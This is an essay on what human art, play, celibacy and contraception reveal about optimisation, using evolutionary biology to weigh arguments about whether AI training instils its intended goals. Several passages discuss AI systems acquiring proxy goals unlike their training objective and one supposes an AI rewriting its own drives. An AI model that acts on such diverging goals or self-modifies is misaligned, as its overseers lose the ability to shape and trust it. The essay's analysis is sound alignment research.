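# What human art, play, celibacy and contraception show about the power of optimisation

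## What is the argument, and what would make it good evidence?

Natural selection shapes every species, including humans, for reproduction, because inherited traits that lead to more descendants spread. Yet people put a lot of time and effort into things that seem to have little to do with having descendants. They paint, carve, and go on playing games long after childhood. A few take vows of lifelong celibacy, and hundreds of millions use contraception to have sex without reproducing.

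Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in this puzzle because they might learn from it about optimisation, meaning any process that repeatedly changes something so that it scores higher on some measure. Natural selection and the training of an AI system are both examples. Human minds are the best-known product of a long and powerful optimisation process, so it seems reasonable to study them to see what happens to behaviour that does not serve the measure. People who have done this have drawn two conclusions, one comforting and the other alarming.

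### Selection, fitness and training

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains the process with an example of Darwin's. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so raise more pups, which inherit the long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respects. These conditions work well enough as a general rule, though philosophers have found exceptions, such as a population in which two types leave equally many offspring but one breeds twice as fast.

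Counting only an individual's own offspring is too narrow a measure of evolutionary success, so childlessness alone does not prove a loss of fitness. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998), a guide to evolutionary concepts for psychologists, describes a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which William Hamilton introduced in 1964. It is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through those of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A child shares half of a parent's genes by descent and a niece about a quarter of an aunt's, so an aunt whose help allows her sister to raise two extra children has spread her genes as much as if she had raised one more child herself.

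Buss and colleagues also sort the results of evolution into three kinds. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness in past environments. A by-product exists because it comes with an adaptation. Bones are white because of the calcium that makes them strong, and the belly button is what remains of the umbilical cord. The rest is noise, random variation that neither helps nor harms. Because the definition of an adaptation refers to past environments, a taste for fatty food is an adaptation if it once helped people get enough calories, even where it now shortens lives.

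A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. One way to train it is to run it on many examples and, after each batch, change every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error (gradient descent). Another is to let it act and make the actions that earned more reward more likely (reinforcement learning).

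### Two inferences from the same facts

We can call the comforting argument the persistence inference. Strong optimisation did not remove non-instrumental behaviour (things people do for their own sake) from humans, so it need not remove such behaviour from AI.

Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, comes closest to this position. Beren is replying to a worry in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The worry is that AI systems, which can copy themselves very quickly, might multiply until resources barely sustain them, and that this competition would eliminate any value that did not help a system spread. Beren answers that humans came out of exactly this kind of struggle and have affection, curiosity and play, so "somewhere the model is wrong".

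Beren, however, thinks selection favoured these traits because they improved fitness. In the talk, play and curiosity are drives to explore, friendship makes cooperation possible, and anger punishes cheats. Beren adds that weaker competition mostly leads to random drift, which reduces fitness and produces oddities that nobody values. A bolder version of the persistence inference would hold that art and play survived without improving fitness, because selection is too blunt to remove such things. The difference matters a good deal for AI. If play lasted among primates because it was useful, it will last among competing AI systems only where it is useful there too. But if optimisation leaves useless traits in place, it hardly matters whether play is useful.

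The alarming conclusion, the proxy inference, is that training will produce minds that want things other than what they were optimised for, because earlier optimisation did. Nate Soares gave a much-discussed version of it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares wrote that optimising apes for inclusive fitness did not make the resulting humans mentally optimise for it. The apes ate because they were hungry, and their human descendants still eat for that reason, even though they can understand genetics.

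Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and on its website, where the page *A lot of people want kids* responds to the objection that plenty of people do want children. They point out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas a species bent on spreading its genes would pay to donate. Very few of history's tyrants used their power to father thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaves the child's personality unchanged and makes the child immune to every illness. They expect that many parents would be delighted, because those parents love their children and care little about their children's genomes.

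New technology plays a large part in this argument. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives the example of food. A liking for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. Such inventions turned a small gap between what people liked to eat and what was healthy into a large one.

One can accept both inferences, because the persistence inference is about which behaviours an optimisation process removes, while the proxy inference is about what the resulting minds want. The persistence inference depends on the proxy inference, since a species whose members wanted nothing except inclusive fitness would have no non-instrumental behaviour to preserve. A painter who paints for love of painting, and whose fame happens to bring a large family, is a good example for the proxy inference because the motive is not reproduction. But the same painter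 is no evidence for the bold version of the persistence inference, because the painting did not reduce the painter's fitness.

The proxy inference therefore requires the human record to show only that people act on evolved drives and do not calculate their fitness. Few people dispute this, but there is disagreement over how much it implies about training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that selection could never have aimed human motives at inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently, whereas a language model learns what "honesty" means early in its training.

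The same facts also have a third reading, which fits neither camp. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues against the idea that a highly intelligent system could pursue a petty goal, such as making paperclips, indefinitely. It cites birth control, monasteries and abstract mathematics as signs that goals broaden as intelligence grows. In its account, a primate's drive for status and new territory turned into rockets and category theory. The essay calls human values "weak evidence", which is fair. Since the same few facts can be read in three ways, we need to specify what they would have to look like to support any one reading.

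### Four conditions

For the bold persistence inference this can be done fairly exactly. The survival of a behaviour is evidence that optimisation spares costly behaviour only if survival would have been unlikely otherwise. The contraceptive pill has been on sale since 1960, which is two or three generations. Someone who believes that selection ruthlessly removes every costly habit, and someone who believes that it removes none, would both expect people to be taking the pill today. The observation cannot decide between them. To be informative, a case has to meet four conditions:

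1. The behaviour has a net fitness cost.
2. People vary in it for genetic reasons.
3. The cost is large enough for selection to act on.
4. The pressure has lasted long enough.

The word "net" matters in the first condition because a trait's benefits can outweigh its harms. Buss and colleagues give the example of testosterone, which rises sharply in boys at puberty and weakens the immune system. Over many generations of men, its benefits presumably outweighed this harm. A habit that uses a lot of resources may likewise bring in more than it uses up, in mates, allies, skills or surviving relatives. The balance can also depend on how common the habit is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if each of two types does better when it is rare, selection keeps both in the population at a stable frequency, where neither is at a disadvantage.

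Selection, however strong, can only act on existing genetic variation. Dairy farmers would profit greatly from cows that bore mostly daughters, yet Buss and colleagues report that every attempt to breed such cattle had failed, presumably because the herds lacked the necessary variation. If people differ in some habit purely because of how their parents raised them, the habit won't change the next generation's genes, however much it reduces reproduction. Similarly, there may be no variant that removes a by-product and leaves the adaptation intact, just as there is presumably no way to have an umbilical cord without a navel.

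The size of a fitness difference matters because chance also affects who leaves descendants. When the difference is very small, this randomness, called genetic drift, outweighs selection. A pastime that left people with a tiny fraction of a child fewer on average might persist indefinitely, and its persistence would show only that selection has a threshold below which it is ineffective.

A harmful trait may also persist because selection has not had time to remove it. The hedgehog's habit of rolling into a ball worked against predators but is useless against cars. *Causes of maladaptation*, a review of why organisms fit their surroundings badly, lists circumstances in which such lags become substantial, including too little variation in the right traits and change that is too large, too sudden or still going on. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*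 explains that after a quick change in the environment, genetic variants that selection once made common remain common for a while, even if they now cause disease. A trait observed at one moment during this evolutionary mismatch may look just like one that selection tolerates.

The test is hard to pass, because evolutionary theory predicts that a behaviour meeting all four conditions should decline. One that held steady would be an anomaly for the theory. Anyone who draws the bold inference from art, play, celibacy or contraception has to show that at least one of them is such an anomaly. Beren's version of the argument is unaffected if none of them is, because it doesn't assume that the behaviour is a net loss.

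### Disequilibrium and display

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that birth rates are low because the human population is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, with dispositions that fit an earlier environment. He notes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep additional ones alive. If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom expects that people would probably evolve to fit them, perhaps by acquiring a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control. On this account, contraception fails the condition about time.

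Lag does not explain dancing, joking and writing poetry. Bostrom notes that people already did many such "useless" things in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended nearly twelve thousand years ago, so selection has had ample time to act on them. He suggests that they serve as costly signals, which are displays that others believe because only those with the advertised quality can produce them. The standard example is the peacock's tail, which a sickly bird could not carry. If he is right, these habits do not meet the condition about net cost.

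The argument from age is a good one, but it rules out only one explanation. A habit may be ancient because it is an adaptation or because it is a by-product of one. Buss and colleagues report that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould considered the fine arts, along with religion, reading and war, by-products of the large human brain. They reply that a by-product claim is a hypothesis like any other, and that whoever proposes one should name the adaptation it comes with and explain why the two go together. Bostrom's division also doesn't settle the case of vowed celibacy, because monastic orders go back some two and a half thousand years, or roughly a hundred generations, which makes them far older than the pill but far younger than dancing.

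### Three ways to lose a behaviour

This argument concerns selection among individuals, but an AI system could also lose a behaviour in other ways. Selection changes a population over generations. Wolves evolve longer legs because short-legged wolves leave fewer pups, not because any one wolf's legs grow. AI systems can undergo something similar if users and companies copy some and drop others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this for alignment, which it treats as a service to humans that reduces an AI system's own replication. Let c be that reduction and rB the expected extra reward an aligned system receives from humans. When rB is smaller than c, alignment has a net cost, as in the earlier condition, and aligned systems leave fewer copies in an ordinary generation. The shortfall grows with c − rB. Aligned systems can still keep their share of the population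 if humans preferentially restore them after a disaster.

Training changes a single system in place. Each step computes how a small change to every parameter would affect the score, so training doesn't depend on rivals, deaths or chance mutations as natural selection does. A habit that lowers the score may therefore come under much more direct pressure than a habit that reduces an animal's fitness. This reasoning doesn't apply to a habit that has no effect on the score, and the evolution of wolves and peacocks is a poor guide to what happens to such a habit.

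Finally, an agent might decide to change itself. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, considers an AI that starts out with a drive like human curiosity. It suggests that the AI might well replace the drive with a calculation of how useful each new piece of information would be, since the calculation would serve the same purpose without leading it into pointless puzzles. This change would depend on the agent's judgement of what serves its goals, not on a population or a training score, and an agent that valued curiosity for its own sake would have a reason to refuse. Human behaviour provides almost no evidence on this point, since a monk can resolve never to act on sexual desire but has no means of deleting it.

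## Why do people follow drives instead of pursuing reproduction itself?

Most people want food, sex, company, respect and healthy children, but few have ever wanted a larger share of the next generation's genes. A monk who keeps his vow of celibacy still has the sexual desire that his ancestors had, but he may have no wish to spread his genes. Evolutionary psychologists usually explain this by saying that humans, like other animals, are adaptation-executers, meaning that they act on evolved drives and do not calculate what would maximise their fitness.

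The phrase comes from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. They argue that selection cannot directly fit a person's behaviour to a particular situation. It acts over many generations on the mechanisms that people inherit, and these mechanisms produce behaviour in whatever circumstances people meet. Some of the mechanisms involve goals, but the goals are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting one's baby.

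Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman named Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would explain her behaviour without referring to her children. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism related to the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene.

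### Old cues in new surroundings

Tooby and Cosmides's *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) discusses incest avoidance. Sex between close relatives reduces fitness, partly because their children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Our ancestors couldn't inspect a possible partner's genes, but children who spent their first years together were usually siblings. Humans appear to have a mechanism that responds to long, close contact in early childhood by reducing sexual interest between those people later.

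In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups almost from birth. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although they were suitable partners. The mechanism that discourages sex between close kin had responded to its usual cue, being raised together, in a place where that cue no longer indicated kinship. A researcher who assumed that people maximise their fitness would look for a hidden advantage, perhaps that strangers are easier to deceive than childhood companions. Tooby and Cosmides complain that people can always construct such an advantage. In their view, behaviour that still raises fitness does so because present conditions happen to resemble past ones, and there is no reason to expect an advantage where they differ.

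The taste for sugar and fat works in a similar way, with learning added. When a receptor on the tongue responds to sugar, the brain registers pleasure, which makes the person want more of that food and learn where to find it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes how this helps an animal reproduce. Sugary food eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps the animal alive through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal doesn't need to know this. It likes the taste of apples, and its brain only has to work out how to get more of them off the tree.

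Many people now have plenty of food, and sweetness is a poor guide to what they lack, but the taste receptor for sweetness and the pleasure it produces have stayed the same. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* observes that if taste buds pursued fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

New circumstances also arise in non-industrial societies. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, acquired tobacco and cannabis only recently. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, cites fieldwork that Bailey published in 1985, when about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with terrible effects on their health. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day for a supply that would last twelve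 hours. Heavy smokers passed up many chances to earn food and goods. Poorer men were also less likely to obtain wives, so smoking probably leaves men with fewer children, though these figures do not include a count of children. Symons does not find this puzzling, because the drugs act on brain chemistry that evolved without them, so there was no reason to expect smoking to be good for fitness.

### Why fitness never became the goal

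It seems simpler for people to want reproduction directly. They would then eat sweet things only when the calories helped them have or raise descendants, and would lose interest in tobacco once they learned how it harms them.

One obstacle, as Carlsmith points out, is that until recently nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky notes that the idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and that biologists have begun to understand the full range of things that lead to reproductive success only in the last century, arguably the last fifty years. An ancestor who set out to maximise inclusive fitness without knowing about costly signals, or about the exchange of favours between unrelated people, would have done it badly.

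Trial and error could not have made up for the missing knowledge. A woman can learn from experience that a berry makes her ill, but the effect of her actions on the spread of her genes becomes clear only over generations, too late for her to learn from it. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, show how serious this problem is for someone deciding how much to help a brother. According to Hamilton's rule, a disposition to help relatives can spread if it leads to help only when C < rB. Here C is what the helper loses in reproduction, B is what the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related, which for full siblings is one half.

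Suppose the woman would have one fewer child if she helped, and her brother would have one and a half more. Half of one and a half is less than one, so her genes would spread better if she refused. She can't learn this from anything she can see, and her family will probably tell her the opposite. Her mother is equally related to both of them, so selection favours mothers who encourage the help whenever the brother gains more than his sister loses. For the brother's genes, her loss counts only half, so selection favours brothers who ask for help whenever they gain more than half of what their sisters lose. In this example, both her mother and her brother would urge her to help.

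General principles wouldn't solve her problem. If she discovered that sex with her brother was bad for her descendants and decided to avoid him altogether, she would lose the benefits of helping him when it was worthwhile. Selection can still produce roughly the right amount of help, because over thousands of generations, variants that make sisters help by about that amount leave more copies than variants that make them help too much or too little. People then inherit a certain strength of feeling for their siblings, but not the calculation that would justify it.

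Our ancestors already had these drives by the time they could reason about distant consequences. Yudkowsky points out that animals had been learning from rewards for millions of years, and that a comparatively small change let them use the new reasoning to get the old rewards. Evolution would have had to rebuild much of the brain at once to replace those rewards with a concept of fitness and enough knowledge to apply it. A human engineer might do that, but selection works by small modifications to what already exists.

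Part of this explanation no longer applies, because anyone can now learn what inclusive fitness is and what increases it. But learning about evolution doesn't change people's drives, so a student who understands Hamilton's rule still has no particular desire to act on it.

### Could any mind have this goal?

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides also make the stronger claim that goals such as maximising one's fitness are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". If they are right, the proxy inference loses much of its support. People's indifference to fitness would be weak evidence about whether optimisation usually instils its own objective, because no process could have instilled the goal of maximising fitness.

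Cosmides and Tooby's 1994 arguments concern minds that have only general methods of learning. Such a mind would lack a measure of success that tracks fitness in every area of life, and it could not observe how its actions affect later generations. It would also have too many possible actions to consider, since their number grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem. These are good reasons to think that a hunter-gatherer with a blank mind and a desire for fitness would have left few descendants, but they do not rule out a mind that starts with the relevant knowledge. Cosmides and Tooby accept that evolutionary biologists can assess the long-run effects of a course of action after several generations, and a mind could start with what those biologists have found.

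Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle care only about reproduction. It would not need a separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving creatures do not reproduce. It could also have this goal without calculating the best possible action. A chess program cannot follow most positions to the end of the game, yet it plays to win by estimating which positions are promising. A man trying to have as many descendants as possible would also have to rely on estimates, and some of them would be wrong.

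A subtler difficulty is that an individual's fitness is not perfectly well defined. Tooby and Cosmides explain in a footnote to the 1990 paper that different sets of genes in the same body reach the next generation by different routes. Mitochondrial genes, for example, are almost always inherited from the mother, so sons rarely pass them on, while most other genes do equally well through sons and daughters. No action is best for every gene. An agent that wanted to maximise its fitness would therefore have to decide which genes to count, but its goal would then be at least as definite as most human goals.

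The stronger claim therefore looks false, although it's very likely that no such mind could have evolved among Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. The human case is still relevant to the proxy inference, but only to a limited extent, because people lack the goal as a result of what brains could know and learn at the time. Carlsmith's objection was that a language model acquires the relevant concepts early in its training.

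### The view from behavioural ecology

Some researchers who apply evolutionary theory to human behaviour put much less weight on ancient drives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* distinguishes the narrow programme of Tooby and Cosmides, which treats the mind as a collection of evolved mechanisms, from a wider field that also includes human behavioural ecology. Behavioural ecologists study how much people's behaviour in a given environment contributes to their survival and reproduction.

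The working assumption behind this research, which behavioural ecologists call the phenotypic gambit, is that few or no constraints prevent people from arriving at the behaviour that maximises their fitness (Stulp, Sear and Barrett, 2016, *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*). People learn from experience and from one another, and they have built much of their environment, so they may be able to keep up when it changes. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote as an opponent, suggested in 1988 that very different social systems could all express a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

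The two schools disagree less than this suggests. Stulp and colleagues agree that organisms have no general-purpose mechanism for maximising fitness, and they report that most other behavioural ecologists agree too. Tooby and Cosmides accept that animals adjust their behaviour to circumstances far too well for it to be an accident, which they explain by saying that the inherited mechanisms are conditional. In the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus*, for example, most individuals start life female, and a female changes sex only once no other fish in her group is bigger. All the fish inherit the same rule, and they can follow it without any idea of fitness. Flexible behaviour is therefore not evidence of a desire for fitness. The two schools still disagree about how well people's mechanisms guide them in conditions that their ancestors never met.

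Behaviour in surroundings like the ancestral ones cannot settle this, because both schools expect it to raise fitness there. The useful cases are those in which following an old cue would now lower fitness. The kibbutz children followed the old cue, but we don't know whether they had fewer descendants as a result. A Swedish study by Goodman and colleagues, which Stulp and colleagues describe, used records covering several generations to test whether having a smaller family was a way of maximising fitness. If it was, people who limited the size of their families should have had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, but they had fewer. The descendants of larger families did, however, have lower social status and educational achievement. The parents' choices therefore make more sense as attempts to raise their children's standing than as attempts to have more descendants, which favours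 Tooby and Cosmides, at least for this population.

The schools also disagree about whether counting children is worthwhile at all. Symons argues that the counts reveal little about what a trait is for. Mammals with the highest fevers may have the fewest young, because they are the sickest, even if fever evolved to fight infection. Tooby and Cosmides compare measuring present-day selection to studying the wind direction at the Grand Canyon, which might explain the last fiftieth of a millimetre of sediment but not the three thousand metres beneath it. Stulp and colleagues reply that without such counts evolutionary mismatch is only an assumption. If a new environment changes people's behaviour without harming their fitness, the behaviour is not maladaptive, even if the environment is very different from the Pleistocene.

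Each side is right about its own question. We can explain how the mind works without birth statistics. But to find out whether behaviour that reduces reproduction persists despite selection, we must first show that the behaviour does reduce it, and that requires the behavioural ecologists' figures. If we discovered that painting comes from an ancient drive, we still would not know whether painters have fewer descendants than other people.

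### Have humans failed by evolution's standard?

People follow drives that sometimes lower their fitness. Soares thinks evolution did not succeed with humans, in the sense that matters for AI, because people kept trading fitness against other things even after they learned the theory of evolution.

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replies that only reproductive success matters, and that humans have had an extraordinary amount of it. Taking a typical great ape species as a mild success, Cannell estimates that humans have done more than ten thousand times as well. If intelligence tended to turn species against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, but there are none. Cannell adds that some people consciously pursue something like inclusive fitness, as the old nobility may have done with its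 talk of bloodlines. If people's other drives led to too little reproduction, the genes behind this conscious drive would become more common.

The missing ruins are weak evidence, since we know of no earlier species that came close to building a city. The size of the human population is a more serious argument, but in the comments on Cannell's essay, a reader called TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. TekhneMakre imagines a gene A whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while each copy of it makes every member reproduce slightly less. A gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A will spread until everyone has it, even if the species dies out as a result, and gene B will disappear.

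Cannell answers that selection also operates between larger groups, where it works against genes like A, and that humans are a success on any reasonable measure. But selection between groups is usually much weaker than selection among the genes within a species. The objection seems sound to me anyway, because if every family in the world doubled in size, the population would soar without any gene becoming more common relative to the others.

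Cannell's figure shows that human drives have not been ruinous, which is reassuring to anyone who fears extinction. But Soares's claim was about what people want, which the figure doesn't measure.

The dispute may also rest on a metaphor taken too literally. Tooby and Cosmides warned in 1990 that evolution has a "goal" only metaphorically. One can instead treat fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. When soot blackened English trees, birds found dark peppered moths harder to see, and dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again. Selection favoured dark wings and later pale ones, and the favoured colour at each stage had, by definition, the higher fitness. Similarly, a breeder who lets only pale moths mate is selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say the breeder is aiming at fitness.

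If we describe human evolution in the same way, selection favoured a sweet tooth, love of children and curiosity, and people still have all three. On this description nothing went wrong, and developers who consistently rewarded one quality in an AI system might reasonably hope to get it. But this description is much easier to give afterwards than in advance. Someone who knew that selection had favoured sexual desire and love of children would still have struggled to predict how many children people would have once they had reliable contraception. General drives can also lead to new behaviour, as when the ancient fear of disease recently led people to eradicate smallpox.

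Genetic variants that leave fewer copies become rarer, whether or not fitness is a target. The adaptation-executer view explains how a behaviour that lowers fitness can still appear when circumstances change and a drive that used to raise fitness begins to lower it. It does not explain how long the behaviour can last. Symons notes that steady selection for a trait usually uses up the genetic variation in it, and where a drive is nearly the same in everyone, selection has little to act on if the drive becomes harmful. Whether Efe men will still be walking nine hours for tobacco in fifty generations depends on how much the habit reduces the number of children they have, and on how far genes explain why some of them smoke and others do not.

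## When does natural selection remove a costly behaviour, and how fast?

Nobody knows how much smoking reduces the number of children the Efe have, or how much genes influence who smokes. Biologists know much more about some traits in other species. Fish in dark caves have lost their eyes, birds on remote islands have lost the ability to fly, and bacteria in a laboratory have lost the ability to feed on a sugar they were never given. These cases give some idea of the conditions required for selection to remove a trait.

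### Ribose, eyes and wings

The bacteria belong to an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, all descended from a single cell. Each day the researchers moved one hundredth of every population into fresh liquid, where the only usable food was a little glucose. The bacteria then multiplied a hundredfold, which took about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers froze samples so they could later revive the bacteria and compare them with their descendants.

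The original strain could also live on another sugar, ribose. Cooper (2000) reported in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* that all twelve populations lost this ability. Bacteria without it had taken over seven populations by generation 500, and made up at least 97% of every population by generation 2,000. Biologists usually suspect that a loss repeated twelve times was an advantage, but the ribose genes might also have been unusually easy to break, so Cooper tested both explanations.

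To measure the advantage, Cooper grew each of seven new mutants, which had lost the ability to use ribose but were otherwise like the original strain, in competition with that strain on glucose. The mutants were about 1.4% fitter on average. To measure the mutation rate, Cooper grew 56 separate cultures of the original strain and counted the mutants in them. About five cells in 100,000 lost the ability to use ribose in each generation, a very high rate. A mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes often causes their deletion.

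Cooper then calculated how quickly the mutants would have become half of a population. Starting from one mutant cell, the 1.4% advantage alone would have needed about 1,770 generations, and mutation alone would have needed more than ten thousand. Together they would have needed about 780, which is much closer to what happened. In a few populations the mutants became rarer again for a time. Cooper attributes this to other mutations with advantages of around 10%, which sometimes arose in cells that could still use ribose and let those cells' descendants temporarily outcompete the mutants. A small disadvantage can therefore persist for a while when the same cells carry a mutation with a larger advantage.

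Ribose was an exception. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured how fast the same populations grew on many other foods that the experiment had not supplied for decades. After 20,000 generations, growth on these foods had improved in 165 cases and worsened in 99. After 50,000 generations, there were more declines than improvements, but the declines were concentrated in populations with faulty DNA repair, which mutated up to a hundred times as fast as the others. In populations with normal repair, improvements still outnumbered declines 80 to 52.

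Cooper had found much broader losses, using a dye that registers respiration. But Leiby and Marx showed that the dye indicated a decline even on glucose, on which the bacteria had plainly improved, so the growth rates are better evidence. They also point out that some of the "unused" abilities may have had a use, because living cells excrete compounds such as acetate and dying cells release their contents. Even so, after 50,000 generations, which in humans would take about 1.4 million years, the bacteria still had many abilities with little or no apparent use, and selection had quickly removed only abilities that were a burden.

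The loss of eyes is harder to interpret. The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has eyes in surface waters but is blind in many caves. According to *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, vision accounts for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that cave fish also save 27% of their energy compared with surface fish because their metabolism has no daily rhythm.

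But spending energy reduces fitness only if the energy would otherwise have produced more offspring. If food is plentiful, an eye that uses a lot of energy may not reduce a fish's fitness. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* reports that Breder, perhaps the most experienced observer of these fish in their caves, doubted that they were short of food, although conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived.

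In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) calculated how large the advantage of blindness must have been. Sighted fish keep entering the caves and breeding there, and these immigrants make up between 0.01% and 1% of the cave fish in each generation. Blindness can prevail only if selection removes genes for sight faster than the immigrants bring them in. Twelve regions of the genome are known to affect the eyes. If their effects add up, the total advantage of blindness has to be at least 48 times the rate of immigration, which puts the minimum between about 0.5% and 50%, depending on that rate.

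Blindness could evolve in an isolated cave even if it gave no advantage, because nothing would remove the mutations that damage eyes. At the mutation rate that Cartwright and colleagues assume, this would take around a million generations. The tetra may have had five million generations, but its caves were not isolated, as they would need to have been for this explanation to be plausible.

Laboratory tests have found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish, though Cartwright and colleagues say that such large advantages should have shown up. They suggest that sighted fish may swim towards the light and leave, which would make eyes rare in the caves even if they did the fish no harm. Alternatively, selection may have favoured a change in development that improves feeding and happens to break down eye tissue.

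The explanation may also vary between species. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes blind cave fish that produce strong electric fields. Producing these fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy budget, so the cave fish are probably not short of food. The paper attributes the loss of their eyes to mutations that selection did not act against.

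Flight is a useful comparison because its value depends heavily on where a bird lives. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* reports that flight has disappeared in 26 families of birds, and that islands without native mammal or bird predators have been important in these losses. More than a quarter of living rail species cannot fly. Large flight muscles may be worth maintaining on a mainland, where they help a bird escape predators such as foxes, but on an island without predators a bird can do better with smaller flight muscles and larger legs. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* describes this shift in many island birds.

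There is some evidence that birds put the energy they save by losing flight into reproduction. *Convergent genomic signatures of flight loss in birds* compared 226 flightless or weakly flying species with 2,036 flying ones and found that the flightless and weakly flying birds laid more eggs per clutch. This is suggestive at best, because the two groups differ in many other ways. We also know little about how fast birds lose flight, partly because so many flightless species are extinct.

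### How long removal takes

Suppose that a genetic variant makes people more likely to keep up some costly habit. Let *p* be the variant's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population, and let *s* be the proportional loss of fitness that each copy causes. In every generation the odds of the variant, *p*/(1 − *p*), shrink by a factor of about 1 − *s*. The number of generations it takes to fall from a frequency *p*₀ to a lower frequency *p*₁ is therefore about

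*t* ≈ (1/*s*) ln[*p*₀(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₀))]

For a fall from 90% to 10%, the odds go from 9 to 1/9, so the fraction in the brackets is 81. Its natural logarithm is about 4.4. A cost of 1% gives 4.4/0.01, or about 440 generations. At 28 years per generation, that is roughly 12,000 years.

| Cost per copy (*s*) | Generations from 90% to 10% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 440 | 12,000 |
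| 0.001 | 4,400 | 120,000 |
| 0.0001 | 44,000 | 1.2 million |

Cooper's 1,770 generations come from the same reasoning, except that the logarithm is to base two, because Cooper measured fitness as a ratio of growth rates and bacteria multiply by doubling.

In a population where people have two surviving children on average, a variant that reduces this number by 1% in people with one copy means one fewer child for every fifty of them. An anthropologist living in a village would not notice the difference, but it is enough to make a common variant rare in about the time since people began to farm.

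The formula also shows that selection is slow when a harmful variant is very common or rare. A variant that reduces reproductive success by 1% takes about 240 generations to fall from 99% to 90%, and another 240 to fall from 10% to 1%. The fall from 10% to 1% takes far longer if the variant is recessive, meaning that it does harm only in people who inherit two copies. When such a variant is rare, nearly all its copies are in people who have only one, so selection can't act on them. Even if everyone with two copies died childless, the variant would need 90 generations, or about 2,500 years, to go from 10% to 1%.

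### Habits with many genes

Few human habits are likely to depend on a single gene. For traits that many genes affect, biologists use the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* measures selection as the difference between the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average among all adults. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the additive effects of genes. *R* is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

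Suppose adults spend an average of ten hours a week on some pastime, and the average is nine and a half hours if we count each adult once for every child they have. *S* is then minus half an hour. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will spend nine minutes a week less on the pastime (0.3 × 30 minutes). At that rate the average would halve in 33 generations, or a little over 900 years.

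If variants of a thousand genes each have a tiny effect on a behaviour, a small change in the frequency of each variant adds up to a large change in the behaviour, even though no single variant comes close to disappearing. The table is therefore a poor guide to how quickly selection can weaken such a behaviour, and the breeder's equation is a better one.

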